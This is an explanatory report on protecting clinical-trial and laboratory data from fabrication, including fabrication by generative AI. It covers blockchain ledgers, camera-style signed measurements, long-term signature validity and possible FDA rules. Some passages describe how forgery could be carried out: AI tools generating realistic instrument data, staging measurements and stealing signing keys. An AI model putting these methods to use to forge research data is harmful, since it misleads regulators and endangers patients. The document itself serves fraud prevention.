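Sponsors can also give up sole control by using "an independent (distributed) tamper-proof ledger", which EMA accepts may provide security comparable to that of an independent service provider, if the sponsor justifies and documents the choice. In such a ledger, often called a blockchain, several organisations each keep a full copy of the entries, and every new block of entries includes the hash of the previous block. Changing an old entry breaks every later hash, so anyone falsifying an entry would have to rewrite every organisation's copy.

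At least one team has used a ledger in a live randomised trial. *Data Validation and Verification Using Blockchain in a Clinical Trial* (Hirano, Motohashi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at Japan's National Cancer Center of home-based interval training for women who had had surgery for breast cancer. The study began in May 2019 under a government scheme that lets companies try new technology without having to meet existing regulations. Participants used their phones to answer questionnaires about sleep, fatigue and fear of recurrence.

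At the first login, the app created a secret key and kept it on the phone until the participant finished the study. For each answer, the phone calculated a hash from the answer, the key and the previous hash, and sent the answer and the hash to the ledger through two of three relay servers, chosen at random. Until the phone released the key, even someone who controlled the servers couldn't have forged an answer that fitted the chain. After that, the researchers could recalculate the whole chain and check that both servers had delivered the same data. The system also kept accepting data when Amazon's cloud servers in Tokyo failed on 23 August 2019.

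The design is clever and shows who could have changed the data later, but it shows much less about who entered them. Hirano and colleagues concede that someone could tamper with data or impersonate a participant before the ledger receives anything. They lock each account at its first login to prevent impersonation, but the doctor creates the account and hands it over. A doctor could therefore invent a patient, enter the data on a spare phone, and produce a flawless chain of records.

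The ledger was also less independent than it sounds. Its three member organisations all ran on Amazon's servers in one region. Departments at the National Cancer Center and at SUSMED, which built the system, managed the passwords. SUSMED's staff were also among the researchers who reported that the system worked.

Wong, Bhattacharya and Butte (2019), in *Prototype of running clinical trials in an untrustworthy environment using blockchain*, simulated a trial by replaying a finished trial's data through a web portal, and tested whether the prototype resisted tampering. Yaghobian, Sulkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain for Digital Health Governance*, found 892 published studies of ledgers in health care. Only 18 described a pilot or a test with users, and nine of those concerned clinical trials or the running of research. One more study described a real-world deployment. None of these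 19 had sustained routine use after the evaluation ended. The reviewers excluded work that was not peer reviewed, so they may have missed commercial systems. They concluded that nobody has properly tested whether ledgers do better than ordinary databases.

Hirano and colleagues write that a ledger makes sense when people have a motive to tamper and a trusted third party would cost a lot. As an example of the motive, they describe how an employee of Novartis Pharma was involved in manipulating trial data so that the company's blood-pressure drug, valsartan, seemed to prevent strokes. A copy outside the company's control would have been the right defence. But drug companies already deal with a third party that everyone is supposed to trust, the regulator. If FDA stored each day's hashes in a plain database, it would get nearly all the benefit with far fewer parts that could fail.

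### Cameras that sign their pictures

The most developed system for signing data at the source comes from photography. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes an open standard called C2PA. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) explain that a C2PA file includes a "manifest", a signed record of who made the file, how, where and when, and which earlier files it came from. A hash ties the manifest to the picture. Some cameras can keep the signing key in a tamper-proof chip, so a valid signature is evidence that a particular camera took the photograph.

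In an eye trial, a retinal camera that signed its pictures would let the sponsor reject any scan without a signature, however realistic. This check would work whatever software a forger used, as long as honest clinics used the right camera. The EU's rule on marking generated content takes the opposite approach, and its marks work only if the forger uses a tool that adds them.

Balan and colleagues mention adoption of C2PA by camera makers, creative software and image generators, but not by makers of medical equipment. C2PA can cover other kinds of file, since the hash works on any data. Hospital scanners have their own file format, DICOM, which allows but does not require the machine that made an image to sign it. That option doesn't mean scanners sign every image by default, so a sponsor would have to ask each manufacturer what its machines do.

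C2PA's weak point is editing. If someone crops, resizes or filters a photograph, the camera's signature no longer matches the file. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the viewer has to trust the software, and anyone who compromised it could sign anything. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reports that manifests are also easily lost, for example through a screenshot or an upload to a social network. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless the rules of the trial required one.

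### Would handing over everything work better?

Some scientists would rather rely on the amount of data than on signatures. Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, tested how well ChatGPT could forge physics measurements. They asked it for data on a superconducting quantum bit, the basic component of some quantum computers, and it produced four sets of measurements, with noise and sudden jumps, that could all have come from the same device. It didn't need a library of real experiments, because textbook equations describe such devices well.

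They then gave ChatGPT real but unremarkable measurements from a nanowire and asked it to add a peak that physicists would read as a sign of a long-sought state of matter. The change affected a strip a few pixels wide. In a third test, they recorded the background noise of a common laboratory amplifier and had ChatGPT produce new noise with the same strength at each frequency.

ChatGPT did worse over long sessions, losing track of its own changes and failing to return reliably to earlier versions. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend sharing all the original data. A physics paper typically shows five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands, so a forger needs to fake only those few. A whole study produces thousands of files over several months, and their temperatures, settings and times have to be consistent. They consider sharing everything better protection than statistical tests,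 watermarks or a blockchain. A blockchain could show that nobody altered the data afterwards, but it wouldn't stop software from altering each file as it arrived.

The recommendation is sound, but forging a complete archive may not stay difficult. ChatGPT made its data by writing short programs, and a program can write ten thousand files as easily as ten. A patient forger could have an AI build one detailed simulation of the device, including its drift and faults, and use it to generate every file. The evidence that this is out of reach comes from one chat application that struggled in long conversations. Nobody tried to forge a complete archive with better tools. Frolov and Kravchenko limit the claim to the present and report large improvements since 2023.

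For regulators, the nearest equivalent is a bioequivalence study. If 30 volunteers each take two drugs and give 18 blood samples for each drug, the company submits 1,080 concentrations, which also follow textbook equations. The measuring instrument records a trace over several minutes for each concentration. If regulators asked for the traces, the calibration runs and the failed runs, reviewers would have over a thousand curves to examine, all showing the quirks of one real machine. A forger could still simulate these curves, but that would take much more work than calculating the concentrations.

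Frolov and Kravchenko also see some value in proprietary file formats, which only the instrument maker's software fully understands. Current AI tools would probably fail to produce a file that this software accepts. This protection requires no new equipment, since many instruments already write such files, but laboratories should keep the original file and not only a spreadsheet exported from it. However, the protection depends on the format staying obscure, and a forger who owns the instrument has hundreds of genuine files to study. The same obscurity shuts out a reviewer whose agency doesn't have the software, or whose software no longer opens a file from 15 years ago. A published format with a signature would keep forgers out without either drawback.

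### What a valid signature leaves open

The table applies these tools to cases from earlier sections. It assumes that the device could sign its data and that someone outside the organisation received a copy the same day.

| Case | Would the device's signature expose it? | Would the outside copy expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians at Mid-Link made up animals' weights | Yes, those weights would have no signature | No |
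| A sponsor changes a patient's reading after the trial | Yes | Yes |
| Note-writing software invents a blood pressure | Yes, no signed reading would match it | No |
| Someone deletes scores and audit trails | No | Yes, and it would restore them |
| A contractor puts one volunteer's blood in another's tube | No | No |
| A coordinator wears the cuff for an invented patient | No | No |

The last two rows have the same cause, which is that a genuine device will sign its measurement of a false sample. A signature is therefore stronger evidence when the measurement is harder to stage. A balance will sign a weight of 342.7 grams whether it holds a guinea pig or a jar of water. CCIC's reports covered more than 1,000 guinea pigs, each with a starting and a final weight. At one weighing a minute, a technician could produce 2,000 signed weights from jars in about 33 hours, which is cheaper than keeping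 the animals. A curve of drug levels is harder to stage because it requires real blood containing the drug, and 4,000 points of cuff pressure require a living arm.

It helps if the device signs the unprocessed signal. A live animal moves about on a balance, so a ten-second trace of its weight would look quite different from a jar's.

Signing keys can also be stolen. A laboratory has physical access to its instrument and can take it apart, so a determined laboratory could extract a key kept in ordinary memory. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva rank an insider with a budget under $50,000 who compromises a signing key as the top threat. That figure is an assumption, not a measured cost, but it is small compared with the cost of a new drug study. If each device has its own key, stealing one compromises only that device's records. A thief who obtained the manufacturer's key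 could issue certificates for instruments that never existed. Timestamps limit the damage because records stamped before the theft remain valid.

Another weakness is signing too late. Many instruments send their measurements over a cable to an ordinary computer, which writes the file. A signature added there proves only what the computer received, and a program sitting between the two could alter every value on the way. A signature proves more when the key is closer to the sensor. A typed value is the extreme case. The trial software could sign the value 142 for participant 0417, but the signature would prove only that the software had received it.

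Laboratories keep equipment for many years, and most of their current instruments will never produce signed records. They could still timestamp the files. Each night, a server could hash every file the instruments wrote that day and send one combined hash to an outside timestamping service. This wouldn't show that an instrument had made the files, but it would stop anyone from creating data on Friday and passing it off as Monday's.

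Legitimate edits also invalidate a signature, because any change to a file changes its hash. Hospitals remove patients' names from scans before sending them to a sponsor, and programmers convert units and merge tables. The usual solution is to keep the signed original at the site and record every later step so that an inspector can repeat it. A neater method for names is for the machine to hash each part of the file separately and sign the list of hashes. The site can then delete the name but leave its hash in the list, and the signature on the rest stays valid.

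A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it had calculated an average from signed readings without handing them over, though regulators that can demand the data hardly need such a proof. Balan and colleagues note that current systems can't fully verify the stage where people collect and process raw data.

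### Signatures that have to last 25 years

EU law requires sponsors and investigators to keep a trial's essential records for at least 25 years. A signature made in 2027 may therefore still need to be convincing in 2052, and events this week gave good reason to ask whether it will be.

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased AI models and did not name the affected methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST. Those newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of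 2027.

Three days earlier the National Security Agency, which oversees the security of the US government's most sensitive networks, had issued its own warning, telling the people who run those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately (NSA, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

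Outside experts have tried to work out what is broken. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from the agency's list of methods to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These curves are among the most widely used ways to make short, fast signatures. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the alternatives, so the list might look the same without a new attack. Both recommend moving quickly.

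This matters for signed trial data because C2PA's signature methods include two such elliptic curves, Ed25519 and P-256, according to Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva. A laboratory that forges animal weights won't be able to break either curve next year. Valsorda reads the official wording as a hint that an attack may still take more money than most organisations have. But attacks get cheaper, and more organisations could be able to afford one within 25 years.

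Once a signature method is broken, reviewers can't tell genuine old records from forgeries. Suppose that plate reader 5521 and the timestamp service both used a weak elliptic curve in 2027, and that by 2031 anyone can calculate a private key on that curve from the public one. A forger could then write a new file, sign it as reader 5521 and add a timestamp for 12 May 2027, and the file would pass every check a reviewer ran in 2033.

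Archives can keep old signatures useful as evidence by timestamping the records again before the old method fails. For example, in 2028 an archive could hash the file, its signature and its old timestamp together and get a new timestamp from a service that uses a post-quantum method. A reviewer who checks the new timestamp can then tell that all three existed in 2028, when forging the old signature was still infeasible. Someone has to do this for every archive, and repeat it whenever the newer method starts to look weak.

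Signature schemes could weaken sooner than expected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its researchers, using an AI model, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working systems depended on HAWK. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch methods as the real measure of readiness.

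Instruments are hard to switch to new signature methods. The NSA warns that keys and signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that buyers may have to replace the equipment. A plate reader bought in 2027 could easily be in use in 2040. The chip near the sensor gives the strongest proof of origin but is the hardest part to change. Labs could easily replace a separate signing box on the bench, but it is easier to cheat. The new signatures are also bigger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for elliptic-curve signatures. The 15,000 readings in the blood-pressure trial would need 36 megabytes of signatures, which is trivial for a server, though an inexpensive monitor might need a better processor.

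A copy that the regulator received in 2027 avoids much of this. If FDA's archive holds the reader's file, or only its hash, the reviewer in 2033 can check the submitted file against it without relying on any signature. This works only if FDA has looked after its archive.

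## What could regulators require, and at what cost?

Few laboratories will sign their files or send copies to an outside archive unless a regulator asks them to. In the United States, the request can take four forms. Congress can pass a statute. FDA can write a binding regulation under an existing statute, but only after publishing a draft and taking comments. FDA can issue guidance, which is usually quicker but only recommends. Or FDA can recognise a technical standard written by an outside body, so that a company can simply declare that its tests meet it.

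The table compares the main options with the four ways a false value gets in.

| Option | What it would take in the US | Clinic invents patients | Laboratory invents a test | Sponsor alters data | Note software invents a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files and audit trails | Nothing new to ask for them; a regulation to receive them routinely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if a device file exists |
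| Signed main outcomes | A standard, then guidance or a regulation | Only if nobody stages the reading | Only if nobody stages the test | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report suspicions | Regulation | If the sponsor notices | If the sponsor notices | No | Probably not |
| Laboratories that the regulator picks | Probably a statute | No | Often | No | No |
| Search for duplicates | Nothing new | Copies only | Copies only | No | No |
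| Kept samples and calls to participants | Regulation | Yes | Yes, if someone asks for the samples | Rarely | No |
| Labels for generated values | Data standard and guidance | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of these ideas are older than generative AI, and their supporters were thinking of fraud such as photocopied records and swapped blood samples. Three recent works address generated data, but a regulator worried about forgery would have to adapt all of them. Frolov and Kravchenko, the physicists who had ChatGPT forge measurements, wrote for their own field. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* is for people who review published trials. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues write for drug regulators, but about data that is openly synthetic.

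### Original files, sent or held ready

Frolov and Kravchenko want scientists to share every original file. A regulator taking that approach would receive the instrument's own output and the audit trails with each application. A milder version would leave the files at the laboratory, which would have a day or two to send any that FDA picks.

FDA can already do most of the milder version, because laboratories under its good laboratory practice rules must let the agency copy their records. Guidance could add a deadline. Routine submission would probably need a regulation, since FDA's regulations list what an application must contain.

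Storing the raw data would cost very little. A bioequivalence study with 1,080 blood samples might produce 1,500 instrument traces, including calibration and failed runs. At a megabyte each, they would fit on a cheap memory stick. The main expense would be reviewers' time. At a minute per trace, one study would take 25 hours to read, so software would have to do the first pass.

The main objection is that a generator can write instrument files too. A short deadline helps against a laboratory that has only a worksheet and a report, but a well-prepared forger could probably produce 1,500 traces overnight. A better safeguard is for the laboratory to send out a hash of each day's files during the study. Years later, FDA could ask for a few files at random, and only files that existed at the time would match. A forger could still prepare everything in advance, but would have to do so for every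 study, without knowing which files FDA will want.

### Signed measurements for the main outcome

Camera makers and a few research teams have built systems that digitally sign data at the source, but not to meet a drug or device regulator's rule. A sensible rule would start with a trial's main outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, because a false value does the most harm there.

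FDA does not regulate most laboratory instruments, so it can't order the maker of a plate reader to add a signing key, but it can say what evidence it prefers. An outside body could write a standard for signed measurements, and FDA could then recognise it and promise fewer questions to applicants who use it. A binding rule would make sense only once enough instruments that sign their data were on sale.

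If a blood-pressure trial had 100 sites with three monitors each, and a signing monitor cost $200 more than an ordinary one, the extra cost would be $60,000. That would be negligible for a drug company, but it would be 12% of the budget of a $500,000 academic trial. Laboratories would pay more because many of their instruments cost tens of thousands of dollars and last for 15 years.

Many trial outcomes, such as a pain score or a doctor's judgement that a patient has improved, don't come from an instrument that could carry a signing chip. Requiring signed data would therefore protect some trials much better than others, and a sponsor might even choose an outcome that escapes the rule. That is a reason to limit the requirement to outcomes that an instrument already measures. Other outcomes would be no less protected than they are today.

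The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced this week are also a reason not to name a particular signature method in a regulation, because FDA rulemaking can be slow. FDA took eight and a half years to abandon a proposed rule on falsified data. A regulation should require signatures that nobody can forge and leave the choice of method to a standard that FDA can replace quickly.

### A duty to report suspected falsification

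That abandoned rule originated in the 1990s, when FDA discovered that one clinical investigator had falsified data in studies supporting 91 applications from 47 sponsors. FDA asked why nobody had reported this. Some sponsors that suspected an investigator had simply left out that person's data, or removed the person from the trial, without telling FDA why. The investigator could then work for another sponsor.

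FDA's proposed rule *Reporting Information Regarding Falsification of Data* (2010) would have required sponsors to report within 45 days anyone who had, or might have, falsified data in a study on people or animals. It defined "falsification" more broadly than research misconduct policies do, including "creating data that were never obtained". Its examples included a participant who did not exist and a blood sample from someone other than the person on the label. The definition doesn't depend on how the data are falsified, so it would cover generated records without any changes.

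Sponsors would not have had to prove anything or know whether the person meant to deceive. They would not have had to report honest mistakes such as swapped digits, so the rule would probably not have covered a blood pressure that note-writing software made up.

FDA estimated that the rule would cost at most $15,330 a year, based on up to 73 reports that would each take five hours, or about $210. It expected only three of the 73 to concern laboratory studies. FDA based these figures on the reports it was already receiving and left out the cost of investigating each report.

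Drug and device companies criticized the proposal, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Cancels Proposed Rule On Clinical Trial Malfeasance* (2018). FDA withdrew it in September 2018, during a review of old rules meant to reduce the burden on industry. The withdrawal notice, FDA's *Use of Materials Derived From Cattle in Medical Products* (2018), is named after an unrelated proposal that FDA dropped the same day. In the notice, FDA argued that it was already adequately informed of falsification, since sponsors must report when they end an investigator's participation and ethics boards must report when they suspend a study. Some people found the timing odd because China was cracking down on faked trial data, as Retraction Watch pointed out in *As China cracks down on faked drug trial data* (2018).

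The debate resumed within a year. Mondaq's *Aaron Josephson Weighs In on Debate Over FDA Data Falsification Rule* describes FDA's announcement that the application for Zolgensma, a newly approved gene therapy, contained manipulated data from animal tests. The manufacturer, AveXis, had learned of the allegations in mid-March 2019 but did not tell FDA until 28 June, after the product was approved on 24 May. If the 2010 proposal had been in force and had covered these mouse tests, its 45-day reporting deadline would have fallen at the end of April, more than three weeks before the approval.

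FDA's reasons for dropping the rule also look weaker now for laboratories, because both of the duties it cited apply to trials in people. Under the laboratory rules, a sponsor that ends a laboratory's part in a study has to tell FDA within 15 working days and explain why, but only if the study belongs to an application that FDA already has. A device company that stops trusting a laboratory before it applies can hire another one without telling FDA.

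Still, sponsors under a duty to report can report only what they know. Lenz argues that they can't see copies in other companies' reports, and that many device firms lack the expertise to judge a report. The rule would have done little to expose Mid-Link or CCIC.

A reporting requirement could also produce too many reports. FDA's 2010 draft set no minimum amount of evidence for a report, although FDA asked for comments on whether it should. Most of the sites that a statistical screen flags are honest, and a cautious sponsor might report them all. FDA promised that a report would not count as a finding of guilt, but a doctor could still lose work over one. A sensible rule would require sponsors to report only suspicions that they have looked into and failed to explain.

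A worse problem is that sponsors could avoid having to file reports by not checking their data. The proposal added no duty to monitor more closely, and FDA's current guidance lets a sponsor choose never to open an audit trail. A new rule would work better if it also required sponsors to review the records behind the main outcome.

FDA wrote in 2018 that the withdrawal did not prevent it from trying again. It would have to start over with a new proposal and new comments.

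### Accredited laboratories, and laboratories the regulator picks

FDA encourages device companies to use laboratories in its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), which Congress has written into the device statute. Alston & Bird's *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) explains how the scheme works. FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit the testing laboratories. A company that uses an accredited laboratory can submit a test summary with a declaration that it followed the standard. FDA then generally does not intend to ask for more information about the methods.

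The scheme saves time, but it could make fabrication harder to find. FDA's analysts caught CCIC because the full reports listed each guinea pig's weights, which a summary usually omits. Accreditation assessors mainly check whether a laboratory is competent, and a competent laboratory can fabricate convincing results. Alston & Bird advises companies to check the data even when the laboratory is accredited. FDA could reduce the risk by having accredited laboratories submit each animal's measurements as a data file with the summary. Software could check the file, and reviewers would need to look at it only if the software found a problem.

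Accreditation also doesn't change who chooses and pays the laboratory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions.

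FDA could run device testing in a similar way, with companies paying into a fund and the agency assigning a laboratory. This would probably need a statute, since companies now choose their own contractors. The tests themselves would cost about the same, but FDA would need staff to run the scheme, and companies would complain about delays and about losing laboratories that know their products. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the rechecks.

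Rechecking is less likely to expose forged results for device tests than for factory chimneys. Most catheters are made of safe materials. If a laboratory invents a passing result for a safe catheter, the catheter will also pass when FDA repeats the test, and the forgery will go undetected.

A better check would be to send the laboratory a material known to be toxic, disguised as an ordinary device. A laboratory that runs the test will report dead cells, while one that invents results will probably report a pass. If a laboratory invents 30% of its tests, one disguised sample has about a 30% chance of exposing it, and five have about an 83% chance. Cell tests are cheap, and a group of device companies could share the cost today without a new rule. Disguised samples would be harder to justify in animal tests, because honest laboratories would end up poisoning animals.

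### Searching every submission for copies

FDA already compares some of the files it holds from different companies, and it needs no new power to do so. Nobody else can, because each company sees only its own reports.

The search gets harder as the collection grows. Chance alone would produce about 16 matching pairs among CCIC's 1,000 guinea pigs, but about 160,000 among 100,000 animals. A third weighing would cut the 160,000 to roughly 1,600. The software therefore has to look for pairs of reports that share many animals. It also needs the weights as data, so scanned reports have to go through text recognition first, which would probably account for most of the cost.

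A check for copies would usually miss generated data, because a generator can produce new data each time. It could still catch a laboratory that reused one generated table for several customers to save effort, and without the check, regulators would soon receive photocopied data again.

False matches are the other main worry. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that a wrong flag can delay sound evidence and damage reputations, and that forgers will learn to pass each test as it becomes routine. It recommends using flags only to decide what people should examine, and publishing the tools' error rates. FDA did something close to this with CCIC when it gave the laboratory a chance to explain the matches before rejecting its data.

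FDA could also let device companies use the search. A company would upload a laboratory's report before applying, and FDA would say only whether the data resembled something in its files. This would solve the problem Lenz describes without revealing anyone's secrets, although FDA would have to limit the number of queries so that forgers couldn't use the service to test their work.

In Europe the same search would first need a shared archive, which the notified bodies lack.

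### Keeping the blood and calling the patient

US law already requires some physical evidence. In the generic drug scandal of the late 1980s, some companies put the brand-name drug through bioequivalence studies in place of their own product. FDA responded by requiring the laboratory running the study to keep some of the tablets it used, generally for at least five years after approval. An inspector can take these samples and check what they contain. The laboratory keeps them, rather than the drug company, which makes a later switch harder.

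The rule covers tablets but not the volunteers' blood, which recent forgers at Indian contractors tampered with. FDA could extend the rule by regulation to require contractors to freeze what is left of every blood sample. After the study, FDA would choose 60 of the 1,080 tubes at random and have another laboratory check whether each came from the right person. If a contractor had swapped 5% of the tubes, the chance of finding at least one would be about 95%. At $100 a test, this would cost $6,000 plus freezer space, which is little compared with the cost of the study.

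No software can get around this check. To pass it, a contractor would have to find 30 people, give them the drugs and draw their blood on schedule, which is most of the work of running the study.

The objection is privacy, because identity tests normally use DNA. Forensic laboratories compare a small set of markers chosen partly because they reveal little about health, and FDA could require contractors to destroy the results after the comparison. Volunteers would still have to agree in advance. Stored plasma also contains very little DNA, so FDA would need to show that the test works on samples that have been frozen for years.

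Good laboratory practice rules already require laboratories to keep tissue from animal studies. CCIC's archive had none, so the gap there was in inspection.

Participants in larger trials can be asked whether they took part, as they were in the European stroke trial. A hospital's patient office could do this routinely by calling a sample of participants, asking whether they joined the trial and attended on the recorded dates, and telling the monitor only yes or no. If each call takes half an hour of staff time, checking 50 people in a trial of 500 would take 25 hours, compared with the tens of thousands of hours that monitors spent on I-SPY COVID.

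Some participants will have died, moved or forgotten the date. A dishonest site could also supply a friend's phone number, so callers should use the number in the hospital's own register. Sponsors would need to mention the call in the consent form, and ethics committees would have to approve it. That seems a small burden for the strongest available check on whether a patient exists. But the call can check only whether someone took part, because few people would remember whether a nurse measured their blood pressure on a particular day.

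### Labels for generated values

Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues recommend tagging synthetic values. They point out that no US policy or authority specifically supervises the safe use of synthetic data, so for now any complaint about harm would go to the courts under general laws.

Regulators could require the tags through the data standards that companies already follow. The file that accompanies a standard table labels each column's origin with terms such as "collected" and "derived". Adding a term for generated values would be easy, but it would apply to a whole column, and a trial may contain one invented blood pressure reading among thousands of real ones. Each value would need its own tag, which would require changes to data-entry software and to hospital systems that sponsors don't control.

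Labels could expose the invented value in the doctor's note, but only if the coordinator copies the label along with the number into the trial's form. They won't stop a forger. A simple alternative is to add a question to the form about where the coordinator read the value, with the monitoring device's display and an AI-written note among the choices. Answering would take a second or two for each main measurement, and the answers would show the sponsor's monitors which values to check first.

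### Sanctions

FDA's main tool against dishonest device laboratories is to reject everything they produce, as it did with Mid-Link, SDWH and CCIC. Its public list gives their names in Chinese as well as English, which may make it slightly harder for them to reopen under a new English name. FDA also still sends ordinary warning letters to laboratories elsewhere. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) mentions one to a laboratory in India in the last quarter of 2025. FDA has given similar warnings to makers of drugs and biological medicines about their contractors and investigators, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026).

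Rejecting all of a laboratory's data is quick and threatens its whole business. But much of the cost falls on device companies that hired the laboratory in good faith and must pay to repeat the tests. The laboratory also has less protection than under the formal procedure in part 58, which requires FDA to offer a testing facility a hearing before disqualifying it.

The Application Integrity Policy is aimed at companies that apply for approval. It came out of the same generic drug scandal, after a congressional inquiry that began in 1988 found bribery of officials and false data. According to Alston & Bird, a company under the policy must cooperate with federal investigators, remove the people responsible from regulated work, pay for an extensive independent review and submit a corrective plan signed by its executives. FDA then inspects again. To replace false data, the company must file a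 new application that a senior manager certifies is truthful.

According to Alston & Bird, the policy covers data made unreliable by negligence or inadequate procedures as well as by deliberate fraud. This gives device companies a reason to choose laboratories carefully, but it could also punish a small company for missing a problem that only FDA could have seen.

Debarment bars a person from working for any company that has a drug application pending or approved. Congress created it in 1992, again in response to the generic drug scandal. It usually requires a criminal conviction, so it can take years, and it is of little use against a laboratory manager abroad whom no American court will ever try. The statute concerns drugs, so Congress would generally have to extend it to reach someone who invented data only for device companies.

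All three sanctions work only after someone has found the forgery, and rejecting all of a small laboratory's data is already close to the harshest action FDA can take against it.

### Who would bear the costs?

Large drug companies could afford every option in the table, but small device firms and universities could not. Requiring everyone to use instruments that digitally sign their data and to make daily deposits would probably end some honest trials of cheap old drugs, which companies have no reason to run.

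It would be fairer to limit the strictest demands to studies that support a marketing application, and to their main outcomes. An academic trial that tests an old drug for a new use would be exempt if its results never went to a regulator. But if a company later wanted to use that trial, it couldn't recreate the missing evidence, because measurements have to be signed when they are taken. Regulators would have to accept older kinds of proof in such cases, at least for some years.

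Shared services would also help. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* argues for common screening tools, because researchers in poorer countries can't pay for licences and already attract more suspicion. The same argument applies to tools for signing and timestamping data. A free timestamp service run by a regulator would cost little per user and would suit a hospital in Pune as well as a company in Boston.

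Regulators also have limited staff. FDA's device centre clears roughly 3,000 products a year by comparing them with devices already on sale. If new data added an hour of staff time per product, the work would occupy about two people, and two days per product would occupy more than 25. So any rule that sends more data to FDA has to come with software that reads most of it, but the centre has lost many of its AI specialists. EMA is also short of statistical programmers.

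### What Operation TrialBlazer changes

In the same week of June 2026 that FDA published its letter to CCIC, its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), announced a plan to speed up American drug research (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). The plan is a response to China, which now starts more early trials than the United States. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) lists measures to cut delays and unneeded paperwork, and it contains no new duty to prove where data came from.

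FDA now expects companies to send less data before a drug's first test in people. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), FDA no longer expects data at that stage to show that the company's laboratory methods have been validated, and it may accept shorter tests of the drug's stability. FDA presents this as a clarification of existing rules. FDA (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months. The risk from fabrication seems small because these trials involve few people and companies can submit the missing data later.

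The revised draft guidance on later trials matters more. FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approves a drug, though it has accepted one in many recent cases, and the draft lists one trial with supporting evidence as the first option. Two independent trials are a strong defence against false data because a forger would normally have to corrupt both. If, for illustration, 2% of trials contained undetected fabrication serious enough to reverse the result, both trials would be corrupt for about one drug in 2,500, compared with one in 50 when there is a single trial. The supporting evidence would catch some errors, but the difference would be large on almost any assumption.

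FDA could make up some of the loss by adding proof of origin to the draft's criteria for judging a single trial. It would then expect a company relying on one trial to have signed measurements or an independent copy of its main results. Under the draft, FDA would already judge the trial partly on how well the company ran it, including how complete the data are, and would prefer one with many sites, which also makes statistical monitoring more effective. Adding proof of origin would take only a few sentences in the final guidance. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026.

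According to Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, FDA formally launched the plan's pilot programme that month. The programme pairs drug companies with research institutions that help prepare their first applications. An institution that saw the original laboratory files could act as an independent witness, but under the proposal FDA put out for comment in June, it would advise the company on the application.

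Some people want to go further and favour American data. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) mentions calls to change how FDA inspects trials in China, and discusses higher fees for applications without any American trial data. Better access for inspectors in China would address a weakness. A fee based on location is a poor substitute for checking the data, because it would also fall on honest foreign trials and would miss manipulation at American sites, such as an early case involving blood samples in Houston.
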